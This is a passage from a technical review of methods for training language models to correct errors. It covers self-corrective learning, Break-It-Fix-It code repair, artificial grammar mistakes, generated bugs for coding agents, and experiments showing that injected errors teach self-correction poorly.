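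The table doesn't show that the corrector would improve GPT-3 Instruct in practice. On GPT-Neo's drafts, it made 9.6% of the correct programs wrong on the four arithmetic datasets and 34.5% on GSM8K. If those rates carried over, rewriting every draft would lower GPT-3 Instruct's accuracy from 84.9% to about 83% on the arithmetic datasets and from 36.8% to about 32% on GSM8K. This is only an estimate, since the rates could differ with another drafter, but it shows that the corrector's benefit depends heavily on knowing which drafts are wrong.

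The toxicity results are more convincing because the corrector rewrote every draft. Toxic continuations fell from 18.2% to 2.5% for GPT-3 and from 27.5% to 2.3% for GPT-3 Instruct, apparently on the same measure as before.

### Which steps matter

Welleck and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The maths results again appear to be for wrong drafts only, since the full procedure's score matches its score in that setting.

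| Version | Accuracy, four arithmetic datasets | Coverage, CommonGen |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter alone | 49.02% | 91.38% |
| Full procedure | 78.24% | 94.55% |
| Without weighted sampling | 77.25% | 93.49% |
| Without pairing by value | 62.35% | 91.76% |
| Without exploration | 73.49% | not tested |

Pairing each draft with a higher-scoring correction matters most. Without this requirement, the correction can be worse than the draft, and the corrector learns to produce a different answer rather than a better one. Accuracy still rises to 62.35% because a different answer can be right when the first is wrong, but almost all of the improvement on CommonGen disappears.

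Weighted sampling adds only one point in maths. The value function there is either 0 or 1, so this gain comes from similarity alone. On CommonGen, the weighting accounts for about a third of the total improvement, perhaps because coverage can be partial and α can favour corrections that add several missing words.

Exploration raised accuracy from 89.20% to 99.17% on MultiArith and from 17.60% to 23.96% on GSM8K. Part of the gain may come from a larger pool of answers, since the version without exploration used only pairs from the drafter. Sampling the drafter more often to fill a pool of the same size would have separated the effect of pool size from that of exploration itself.

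### Problems that drop out of the pool

The drafter must find a better answer before the corrector can learn from it. With a score of 0 or 1, a prompt produces no pairs if all of its answers are wrong or all of them are right. If the drafter has a chance p of being right and makes N independent attempts, the first outcome has probability (1 − p)^N and the second p^N. The chance of getting at least one pair is therefore

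1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

| Drafter's chance of a right answer | Chance of a pair, 10 samples | Chance of a pair, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Suppose a training set has 1,000 problems that the drafter solves half the time and 1,000 that it solves 1% of the time. With ten samples per problem, about 998 of the easier problems produce pairs, but only about 96 of the harder ones do. The harder problems fall from half of the original set to 9% of the problems with pairs, so the corrector gets less practice on the problems where the drafter needs more help.

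Easy problems also drop out, which matters less because there is little to fix. Still, a mistake the drafter makes on one attempt in a hundred will usually be missing from the pool.

A newer model shows a similar spread. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on DeepMath, a large set of math problems. The model nearly always solved about 40% of the problems and nearly always failed on about 18%.

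Exploration produces pairs for some hard problems that had none, because the corrector may succeed where the drafter doesn't. Suppose the drafter solves a problem 1% of the time and the corrector can fix 5% of the wrong drafts. Adding ten rewrites to the ten original samples raises the chance of getting a pair from 9.6% to about 46%. If the corrector is no better than the drafter, the chance rises only to 18%. More rounds don't help if neither model ever finds a right answer.

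Adding answers from other sources to the pool helps, and Welleck and colleagues allow it. If the pool includes a reference answer, any prompt with a wrong draft produces at least one pair. For the hardest prompts, however, the reference would be the only correction available, so the similarity term would not affect which correction is chosen.

If the drafter is weak, self-corrective learning can start with no improving pairs to train on. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) tested variants of the method on 500 training and 500 test questions about general facts. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B made one attempt at each question and one correction of each attempt, the first round produced no improving pairs.

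They also tested a setup close to Welleck and colleagues' method, with a fixed drafter, a corrector that continues training from one round to the next, and only pairs in which the correction scored strictly higher than the draft. This setup raised the accuracy of Phi3-mini, the stronger of their two models, from 29.4% to 37.4%. Qwen stayed at 21.2%, even with five attempts per question and five corrections of each. These are the best results from any round, so they somewhat overstate how well the setup works.

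Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added pairs in which both the draft and the correction were right. This made no difference for Phi3-mini and lowered Qwen's score slightly, to 20.6%. Such pairs resemble unchanged pairs, but they teach copying less directly because the second answer can be a complete rewrite of the first.

### What a flawed value function teaches

A value function that checks only the final number accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and self-corrective learning can then use that reasoning as a correction. In Jennifer's grooming problem, the right answer is 20 hours and the question also mentions 20 minutes, so a program that just prints 20 would get full marks. The drafter's program only omits the conversion from minutes to hours. Pairing the two would train the corrector to replace mostly sound reasoning with a lucky guess.

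The similarity term can make this worse. When a draft's reasoning is wrong from the start, an answer that keeps that reasoning and happens to end on the right number may resemble the draft more than a sound solution does, so training favors the flawed answer.

Right answers with flawed reasoning are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the right answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step. The checkers found missing steps, unjustified assumptions, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions with right final answers. One solution gave the sum of 1 and the cube roots of 2 and 4 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still ended with the right answer.

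Wang and colleagues found that flawed solutions made up a larger share of right answers on harder problems. To see why, suppose a drafter reaches the right number by luck in 1% of its attempts. About 2% of its right answers are flawed if it also solves the problem properly in 50% of attempts, but half are flawed if it does so in only 1%. Drawing more samples brings hard problems back into the training pool, but their corrections are the least trustworthy.

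Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a test on 32 questions that an earlier model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the questions were selected.

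A second model can check the reasoning, but it makes mistakes too. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and two open models were poor at identifying flawed solutions. *Beyond Correctness* describes a filter that uses a model trained to score individual steps. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. In programming, a compiler checks more reliably whether code follows the rules of the language, and Break-It-Fix-It uses one to verify its fixes.

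Toxicity scores have a different limitation, because they don't measure whether a correction keeps the draft's meaning. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the prompt begins a sentence about what a speaker named Waters called the Trump administration, and the draft continues with insults such as "bunch of idiots". In the correction, Waters calls the administration's support for a trade agreement "a total non-event". The correction is polite, but it attributes a different opinion to Waters. The similarity term should discourage such changes, but a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

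Coverage can reward awkward writing in the same way. Given the words "walk", "park", "bench", "dog" and "sit", the drafter described a dog sitting on a bench in a park. To include "walk", the corrector added a man walking a dog, so the sentence seemed to describe two dogs. Coverage rose, although a person might have preferred the first version.

### Later methods that reuse wrong samples

Several newer methods train a model on wrong attempts followed by right ones, usually without a separate corrector. For instance, Pair-SFT applies Welleck and colleagues' pairing to a single model that both drafts and corrects.

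TrajFusion, a method from Deng and colleagues, puts several wrong attempts into one training example. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answers each problem 16 times. A program groups the wrong attempts by their final answer and picks a short one from each of the most common groups. It joins them with brief remarks that something went wrong, then adds a correct attempt at the end. Problems with more distinct wrong answers get more wrong attempts, up to a fixed limit, and the program discards problems with no correct attempt.

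With 100,000 examples, TrajFusion raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MATH from 48.5% to 51.4%, and on GSM8K from 76.9% to 77.3%, compared with training on the same right attempts alone. With the same average number of wrong attempts, training on examples with different wrong answers led to 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for examples that repeated the most common wrong answer.

Unlike a corrector, the student model in TrajFusion also learns to write the wrong attempts, because the loss covers the whole example. The tests measure how well it solves problems from scratch, so they don't show whether it could repair another model's draft.

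*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the drafts up to date by taking them from the model's latest attempts. Its method, CIPO, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each problem several times and training makes the right answers more likely. CIPO then shows the model some of its latest attempts, has it answer again, and rewards it if the new answer is right. The method gives preference to problems of medium difficulty, where right and wrong answers are both likely.

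CIPO also includes correct drafts, which strict value-improving pairs leave out, and subtracts an extra penalty when the model turns one into a wrong answer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six math tests, again without a draft to correct.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.82% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.83% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, twice as many answers per problem | 61.10% |
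| CIPO | 64.38% |
| CIPO with drafts collected only at the start | 60.47% |
| CIPO without the penalty for breaking right drafts | 57.41% |

The second comparison is the fairest because CIPO also generates about twice as many answers as ordinary training, and there CIPO's advantage is 3.3 points. Without the extra penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones, practising corrections left the model worse than ordinary training did. Collecting drafts only at the start removed most of the benefit, probably because the model soon stopped making the mistakes they contained.

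Ren and colleagues also tested correction directly. On the math part of CriticBench, a test of finding and fixing errors, the model's correction score rose from 67.64% to 75.38%, compared with 70.71% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The score on common-sense questions fell slightly, from 49.07% to 48.72%, so what the model learned from correcting math did not carry over to those questions.

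## Corrupted good code in Break-It-Fix-It

Self-corrective learning gets no pairs from a problem the drafter never solves. Corruption avoids this by starting from a good answer, which a program can damage in thousands of ways. It is harder to make the damaged drafts contain the mistakes the corrector will have to fix in use.

Code is convenient for studying this problem because programmers publish a lot of it and a program can check whether it follows the rules of the language. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) trained correctors to repair code that breaks these rules, starting with artificial errors and then moving towards real ones.

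### Random and heuristic corruption

Yasunaga and Liang collected 3 million Python snippets from GitHub and ran a parser on each one. The parser found errors in about 38,000. They set aside 15,000 of these broken snippets for testing and kept 23,000 for training, but had no corrections for any of them.

Break-It-Fix-It made its first pairs by randomly corrupting working code. A program made eight corrupted versions of each of 2.6 million snippets, dropping, inserting or replacing one to three tokens each time, which gave about 21 million pairs. The corrector trained on these pairs repaired 62.0% of the real broken snippets in the test set. A repair counted if the result had no parsing errors and differed from the broken snippet by fewer than five tokens.

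Real mistakes follow patterns that random corruption doesn't reproduce. In the GitHub data, people dropped parentheses about ten times more often when one pair was nested inside another, whereas random corruption drops them regardless of nesting.

Random corruption rarely produces some real errors. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so a misplaced block often differs from the right version by a matching pair of indentation marks. To produce such an error, random corruption would have to change both marks in the same snippet. The first corrector repaired only 39.4% of indentation errors, compared with 98.3% of missing colons, which a single random deletion can produce. In one case it indented a line but left the next unchanged, so the code still didn't parse.

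Heuristic corruption uses hand-written rules that imitate common mistakes, such as typos, wrong punctuation and mixed-up data types. Yasunaga and Liang had used such rules in an earlier corrector, DrRepair, for DeepFix, a dataset of C programs that students wrote in an introductory course. A compiler checks the repairs, and DrRepair fixed 66.1% of the broken test programs.

### Learning to break code

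Break-It-Fix-It starts with a corrector trained on artificial errors and repeats four steps:

1. The corrector tries to repair the real broken snippets. The parser checks each result, and only the successful repairs become pairs.
2. A second model, the breaker, trains on these pairs in reverse. It receives the repaired code and learns to produce the broken version.
3. The breaker damages working snippets. The parser checks these too, and only the snippets that no longer parse become drafts.
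4. The corrector trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

If the first corrector did as well on the training snippets as on the test snippets, step 1 produced about 14,000 pairs in the first round. In the second round, an improved corrector tried again to repair the snippets that the first had failed to repair.

The breaker learned to make human-looking mistakes. Given a working snippet containing a `raise` statement, it dropped a closing parenthesis from a nested group in one attempt. In another, it wrote the `raise` statement in syntax that Python 3 no longer accepts.

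The table shows repair accuracy on GitHub-Python after two rounds. The middle row gives the result without the breaker, where the corrector trained only on its own verified repairs of real broken code.

| Training | All errors | Unbalanced parentheses | Indentation | Other invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 62.0% | 87.7% | 39.4% | 70.5% |
| Verified repairs of real errors | 88.6% | 92.4% | 83.7% | 92.0% |
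| Verified repairs and breaker | 90.5% | 94.2% | 85.9% | 93.5% |

Accuracy rose most where random corruption had worked worst. For snippets with an unnecessary pair of parentheses, it went from 13.8% to 89.4%. For missing colons, it stayed at about 98%.

Verified repairs of real broken code account for 26.6 of the 28.5 points gained, and the breaker added the other 1.9. On DeepFix, verified repairs raised accuracy from 66.1% to 70.5%, and the breaker raised it to 71.7%. The gain on DeepFix may be smaller partly because DrRepair's rules already imitated students' mistakes, which gave it a better starting point.

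The breaker matters more when real errors are scarce. Yasunaga and Liang tested this by withholding some of the broken training snippets:

| Real broken snippets available | Without breaker | With breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| 11,500 | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| 2,300 | 78.5% | 86.7% |
| None, random corruption only | 62.7% | 63.3% |

The corrector did better with 2,300 real snippets and a breaker than with 11,500 and no breaker. The breaker can apply a mistake learned from a few real examples to millions of working snippets. The last row shows that the breaker can't replace real errors altogether. Without them, it has only random corruption to imitate, and further training adds about a point at most.

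### What the parser adds to back-translation

Break-It-Fix-It resembles back-translation, a method from machine translation. To train a German-to-English system, a developer can use a second model to translate English sentences into German, then train on the resulting pairs. The English in each pair is genuine even if the German is clumsy. In code repair, broken code corresponds to the German and working code to the English.

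Ordinary back-translation does not check either model's output. If the corrector fails to repair a snippet, the breaker still trains on the pair and may learn to turn one broken snippet into another. If the breaker fails to break a snippet, the corrector is trained to change code that was already valid. Back-translation also trains the corrector only on the breaker's output, not on the real broken snippets.

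Yasunaga and Liang removed each of the two differences from back-translation separately. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 84.0% without the parser's checks, and to 84.6% when the corrector wasn't trained on real broken snippets. Removing both, which amounts to back-translation, lowered it to 80.1%.

A corrector trained only on the breaker's checked output scored 84.6%, still far better than one trained on random corruption. The breaker's mistakes can therefore replace most of the real ones, provided the breaker has first learned from real ones.

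The parser is also useful after training, because it can identify broken drafts without a correct version to compare them with, a safeguard that the correctors for maths problems lacked. Working code never has to go through the corrector, so the break rate doesn't matter and repair accuracy is the same as the fix rate.

However, code that parses may still do the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer leaves out a parenthesis and writes `area = (width + margin * 2`. Adding it at the end gives `(width + margin * 2)`, and adding it after `margin` gives `(width + margin) * 2`. Both versions parse and change one token, but with a width of 10 and a margin of 1, the first gives 12 and the second 22. Yasunaga and Liang acknowledged that they couldn't automatically ensure that a repair kept the meaning, and relied on the limit of fewer than five changed tokens. The 90.5% is therefore the share of snippets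 made valid with a small edit, and the share repaired as the programmer intended could be lower.

### Artificial grammar mistakes

No parser for human languages reliably separates correct sentences from incorrect ones, so *LM-Critic* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2021) uses a language model instead. It makes about 100 slightly altered versions of a sentence, with typos or small word changes, and accepts the sentence only if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability than all of them. It compares close variants because a correct sentence with rare words can be less probable than a garbled one with common words.

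On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad sentences, only 68% of the sentences the check accepted were grammatical. It rejected one correct sentence because GPT-2 gave "they tour with" a higher probability than "they toured with". Even so, using the check in the Break-It-Fix-It cycle raised F0.5 by an average of 7.7 points over a corrector trained only on artificial errors. The gain was only 0.5 points when Yasunaga and colleagues started from a strong corrector already trained on human corrections.

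Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu (2020) measured how artificial errors differ from real ones in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian*. Most of their 10,119 real pairs come from Romanian television and radio, with corrections by the national broadcasting regulator. The rest contain typical written mistakes.

To make the artificial pairs, a program introduced errors into 10 million sentences from Wikipedia. It was set to change an average of 15% of the words in a sentence. It replaced a chosen word with a spellchecker's suggestion 70% of the time, and otherwise deleted it, inserted a random word after it or swapped it with a neighbour. It then made similar changes to individual letters. The table compares some of the errors that could be classified by part of speech.

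| Error | Share in real pairs | Share in artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrong preposition | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| Wrong form of the right noun | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Wrong noun | 5.3% | 45.6% |

A large model trained only on the 10 million artificial pairs reached an F0.5 score of 16.6, while a much smaller model trained on about 7,000 real pairs reached 44.4. Training the large model on artificial pairs and then on real pairs gave the best result, 53.8. But when Cotet and colleagues reset the training settings between the two stages, the score was only 45.4, so the benefit of artificial pairs depended heavily on how they were combined with real ones.

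The benefit also depended on how closely the real mistakes resembled the artificial ones. The best model scored 15.6 points higher than the small model on typical written mistakes but only 1.4 points higher on full sentences from broadcasts. Many of the broadcast corrections replace an informal or unidiomatic word, which a model can't learn to do from a spellchecker's list of similar-looking words. In a sentence about a man who got drunk and vomited in a taxi, the model changed "vomat" (vomited) to "votat" (voted).

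Language models can also insert the errors, but the results need checking too. *RoLegalGEC* (2026), which presents a dataset of Romanian legal texts, had several models insert errors into ten sentences each and examined whether the errors seemed natural. One model changed the name of the official gazette, "Monitorul Oficial", to "Monitorul most Official", which a Romanian lawyer is unlikely to write.

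### Deliberate and accidental bugs

Developers now generate bugs to train coding agents, which are language models that can search a software project, edit its files and run its tests. Most of these bugs break no syntax rules. A generated bug typically counts as valid if it makes a previously passing test fail, and a repair counts if the tests pass again. This is a stronger check than parsing because the result depends on what the code does, though only in the cases the tests cover.

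The original code shows an agent the correct result but not the steps for finding the fault. Developers therefore often use a stronger model's successful repair as the training example, or reward the agent when its own repair passes the tests. Corruption still supplies the draft, but a model has to produce the correction.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. For BugInstruct, they told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to insert a subtle bug. For FeatAdd, they told it to add a feature without breaking existing functions, and kept the result if a test then failed. They then had Claude try to fix the bugs and used its successful attempts as training examples.

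The researchers first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 repairs from two existing collections, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then added about 1,200 repairs from a single source. The last column shows the share of the 500 real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test that the model solved after this second stage.

| Source of extra repairs | Origin of the bugs | Files changed per bug | Claude's repair rate | Problems solved |
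|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 49.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Programmers' past changes, reversed | 2.6 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | Rules and rewriting by models | 1.2 | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| BugInstruct | Deliberate bugs by an agent | 1.3 | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| FeatAdd | Accidents while adding features | 4.2 | 41.4% | 51.9% |

Accidental bugs gave the best result, but their lead over R2E-Gym is only about six problems out of 500. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, adding FeatAdd repairs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the same kind of bugs raised it to 42.2%. Sonwane and colleagues expect the method to become less useful as models get better at adding features without breaking anything.

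The kind of bug a model deliberately inserts depends on its instructions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model learned both to insert and to repair bugs. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these bugs worked worst. Telling the model to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining these removals with reversals of past changes from the project's history worked best.

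Wei and colleagues also turned the model's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix. These drafts contain the model's current mistakes, which a fixed corruption program can't guarantee. The full method raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points.

### Realistic bugs and useful bugs

Break-It-Fix-It trains its breaker on a model's repairs, but a developer can also train one on bug fixes that programmers have already made. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 13,407 such fixes from 688 projects to train a 9-billion-parameter model to turn the fixed code back into the faulty code.

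When it made 200 attempts on each of 50 files, 88% of its usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% for a general model that was only prompted to insert bugs. Three software engineers also compared its bugs with real ones, and in 55.9% of cases they judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice. This measures how plausible the bugs looked, since the other bug in each pair had actually occurred. In blinded comparisons in *WitnessGym* (2026), inserted bugs were likewise hard to tell from historical ones.

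Chen and colleagues did not train a corrector on their bugs, so it is unclear whether the added variety helps. *RXSynth* (2026), which describes a collection of Java bugs, cites an experiment in which a selection of artificial bugs close to real ones trained a better model than a larger unfiltered set. But similarity to real errors may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), even injected reasoning errors that closely matched a model's own did not teach self-correction.

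Bugs can also become less realistic during training. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for inserting bugs that it could repair only some of the time. The bugs became harder, as intended, and the model got better at fixing them. Its performance on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had inserted or edited. Tests can confirm that code is broken, but they don't measure whether a bug resembles one a person would write.

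To counter this drift, Choi and colleagues mixed 900 reference bugs from people and language models into the repair training and gave the model an extra reward for inserting similar bugs. Together, these changes raised the average fix rate on four kinds of realistic bugs from 29.1% to 36.1%. Mixing alone reached 29.5%, and the extra reward alone reached 30.9%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, which fits the earlier finding that a small number of real errors helps a lot when a breaker can build on them.

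Valid bugs can also be too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried to repair each generated bug four times. It failed every time on 47 of 63 bugs and succeeded every time on three. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task learns nothing when they all fail or all succeed. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed cases at least once, so its repairs could serve as training examples for those bugs.

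Liang and colleagues built a training method around such cases. The agent first imitated the stronger model's repairs of bugs it could never fix, then practised on bugs it could fix some of the time. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. The score reached 29.1% when the agent practised on self-generated bugs without a stronger model, and 29.9% when the stronger model's repairs were added without the same selection of bugs.

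## Corrupted reasoning steps in an error-injection experiment

Correctors for code tend to improve when the artificial bugs they train on are more like real ones. An obvious next step is to study a model's mistakes, write a program that makes the same ones, and train the model to correct them. David Wu, Shreyas Kapur, Anant Sahai and Stuart Russell tried this with worked solutions in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025). Their program could reproduce almost all the mistakes the models made in multiplication. Even so, the trained models corrected the program's errors far more often than real ones.

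The idea of injecting errors came from self-driving cars. A model trained only on good driving drifted until the car straddled the lane boundary, because none of its training examples showed how to get back to the centre. Its developers solved the problem by randomly shifting the camera's viewpoint during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues hoped that training on solutions with wrong steps could similarly teach a language model to recover from errors, using fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

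### Injecting errors into solutions

The experiment used three small open models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The other was 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Each move in the Sudoku training solutions filled a cell that had only one possible number left.

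For each task, the researchers trained two versions of every model. One version learned only from correct solutions. The other learned from data in which a program had added one to four errors at random steps in 20% of the solutions.

The paper's example multiplies 1234 by 5678. One step adds 9872 and 86380, and the correct sum is 96252. The leftmost column, including the carry, sums to 9, but the program treats it as 10 and writes 106252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", and the line after that gives the correct sum.

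The loss covers the recognition phrase and the right step but not the wrong step, so the model learns to respond to errors without learning to write them. The wrong and right steps act like a draft and its correction, but the model corrects itself in the middle of a solution instead of relying on a separate corrector.

Wu and colleagues chose the error types by reading the mistakes of Qwen and of a Gemma 2 model that they kept out of the main experiment. Half of the injected errors in additions were missing or extra carries. The rest changed one or two digits, or added a small number to the result or subtracted one from it. In Sudoku, half of the errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. Injecting only illegal moves did not teach the models to correct errors. The researchers also tried generating the errors with language models,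 but the outputs often included an admission of the mistake, or the mistake was implausible.

### How closely the errors matched

To check whether the error program can produce the models' actual mistakes, Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication attempts containing a mistake from each model trained on correct solutions. They ran the program 10,000 times at the first wrong step of each attempt. At least one run reproduced the model's mistake exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

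With so many tries, this test is easy to pass. If the program makes a particular mistake once in 2,000 tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 99.3%. In about 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's, the program had more than a 15% chance of making exactly the same mistake, which is better evidence of a close match. Wu and colleagues ran this check only on multiplication.

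### Injected errors and natural mistakes

The experiment tested correction by cutting solutions off right after the first wrong step and having the model version trained on injected errors continue them. Some of the wrong steps came from the error program, and others were natural mistakes by the version trained on correct solutions. The version being tested counted as recognising an error if it wrote the recognition phrase next, and as correcting it if the step after that phrase was right.

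| Model, task and measure | Injected errors | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku, recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication, recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication, recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication, corrected | 99% | 40% |

On multiplication, Qwen recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%. In the 38% it recognised but did not correct, it wrote another wrong step, often the same one. The paper is inconsistent about how often Qwen repeated the same step. It reports repeats in 25% of Qwen's failures to correct, which would be 15% of all cases. Elsewhere, it reports that models almost always repeated mistakes they recognised but did not correct, which would be close to 38% of all cases for Qwen.

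Sampling the continuations more randomly did not close the gap. Giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in the loss also did not close it for Qwen on multiplication.

The effect on whole problems was also small. Training on injected errors raised accuracy by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The training may have taught Qwen to avoid some mistakes in Sudoku. Error correction probably doesn't explain its gain, because a model that recognises 8% of its mistakes can correct only about 8% of its failed solutions.

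### Coverage and context

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking was too hard for the models, since checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it. They added Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find, but the models also struggled with natural mistakes in Sudoku.

They concluded that the problem was context, because learning to correct the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere does not prepare a model for the circumstances in which it makes them.

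Suppose a model gets 98% of additions right. If a program injects errors at random, 98% of them are in additions that the model can do, so it can spot them by repeating the addition and comparing the results. The model's natural mistakes all come from the other 2%, where repeating the addition will probably give the same wrong number. The check on the error program doesn't detect this difference, because it starts at steps where the model has already gone wrong and tests only whether the program could make the same mistake there.

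This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it. More complex ways of choosing where to inject errors did not help, which counts against the explanation unless those methods also missed the steps the models found hard. The Sudoku results are weaker evidence than the large drop suggests, because the program may have left out common mistakes. The scoring also treats a guess as a mistake even if the number is right. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better, but they did not train a model that way for comparison.

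### Small models and toy tasks

The models may have been too small or had too little practice. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got much better results from random errors in an equally artificial setting. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated math problems in which each quantity depends on others. Each error they inserted was the start of a calculation whose inputs were not yet known, which is also the most common mistake of models trained on correct solutions. They put a marker for going back after each error, and the solution then continued correctly.

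A model trained on text in which each step had a 50% chance of an inserted error scored about 94% on the longest problems in one set, compared with 78% for a model trained on the same amount of error-free text. Training on random errors can therefore help a model, even on a toy task.

However, the timing and amount of training mattered. Ye and colleagues also started with models already trained on correct solutions and used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. Training all the parameters worked, but it took as much text as the original training. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with four solutions in each, so their models may have needed much more training.

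Ye and colleagues also found that a model's own mistakes are unusually hard to detect. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. The classifier was right 99% of the time overall, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes.

The gap between artificial and real errors also appears in larger models. Sonwane and colleagues compared deliberate and accidental bugs. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% of problems in all three test runs, and this share fell to 33.0% with the deliberate bugs and rose to 39.4% with the accidental ones. The instructions for making deliberate bugs suggested particular kinds, such as unintended changes to shared data, and most of the resulting bugs were of similar kinds.

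More capable models don't necessarily correct themselves more often. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes that are easy to fix.

### Errors in a model's own text

Another possible explanation is that models have trouble correcting anything they appear to have written themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the model's answer or in the user's message. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but not when it appeared in the model's own answer.

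Tsui compared the share of problems that the model solved in each position and defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in outside text)

If a model reaches the right answer 50% of the time when the error is in outside text and 20% of the time when it is in the model's own text, the blind spot is 60%. The average across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%, meaning they failed to correct nearly two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could have corrected in outside text.

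Tsui traced the blind spot largely to training data. In several common instruction datasets, the typical example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one dataset for reasoning models and 170 in another. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

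The blind spot can't explain the drop that Wu and colleagues measured, because both the injected errors and the natural mistakes were in the model's own text. Their models were also trained to recognise errors in their own text, and they recognised the ones injected by the program very well.

Tsui's headline figure also comes from injected errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as outside text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, so presenting a natural mistake as outside text often isn't enough to get a model to correct it.

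*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on whether models openly reject an error. The researchers placed a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. Repeating the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. The effect was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

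*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. It treats an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and uses ρ for how strongly the disturbance grows. According to the paper, the blind spot occurs when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" overcomes it if the word's strength, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But at ρ = 1.2 this threshold is −0.09, so any word would pass. The formula therefore can't explain Tsui's finding that "Wait" works better than "But" or "However".

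### What this suggests for a separate corrector

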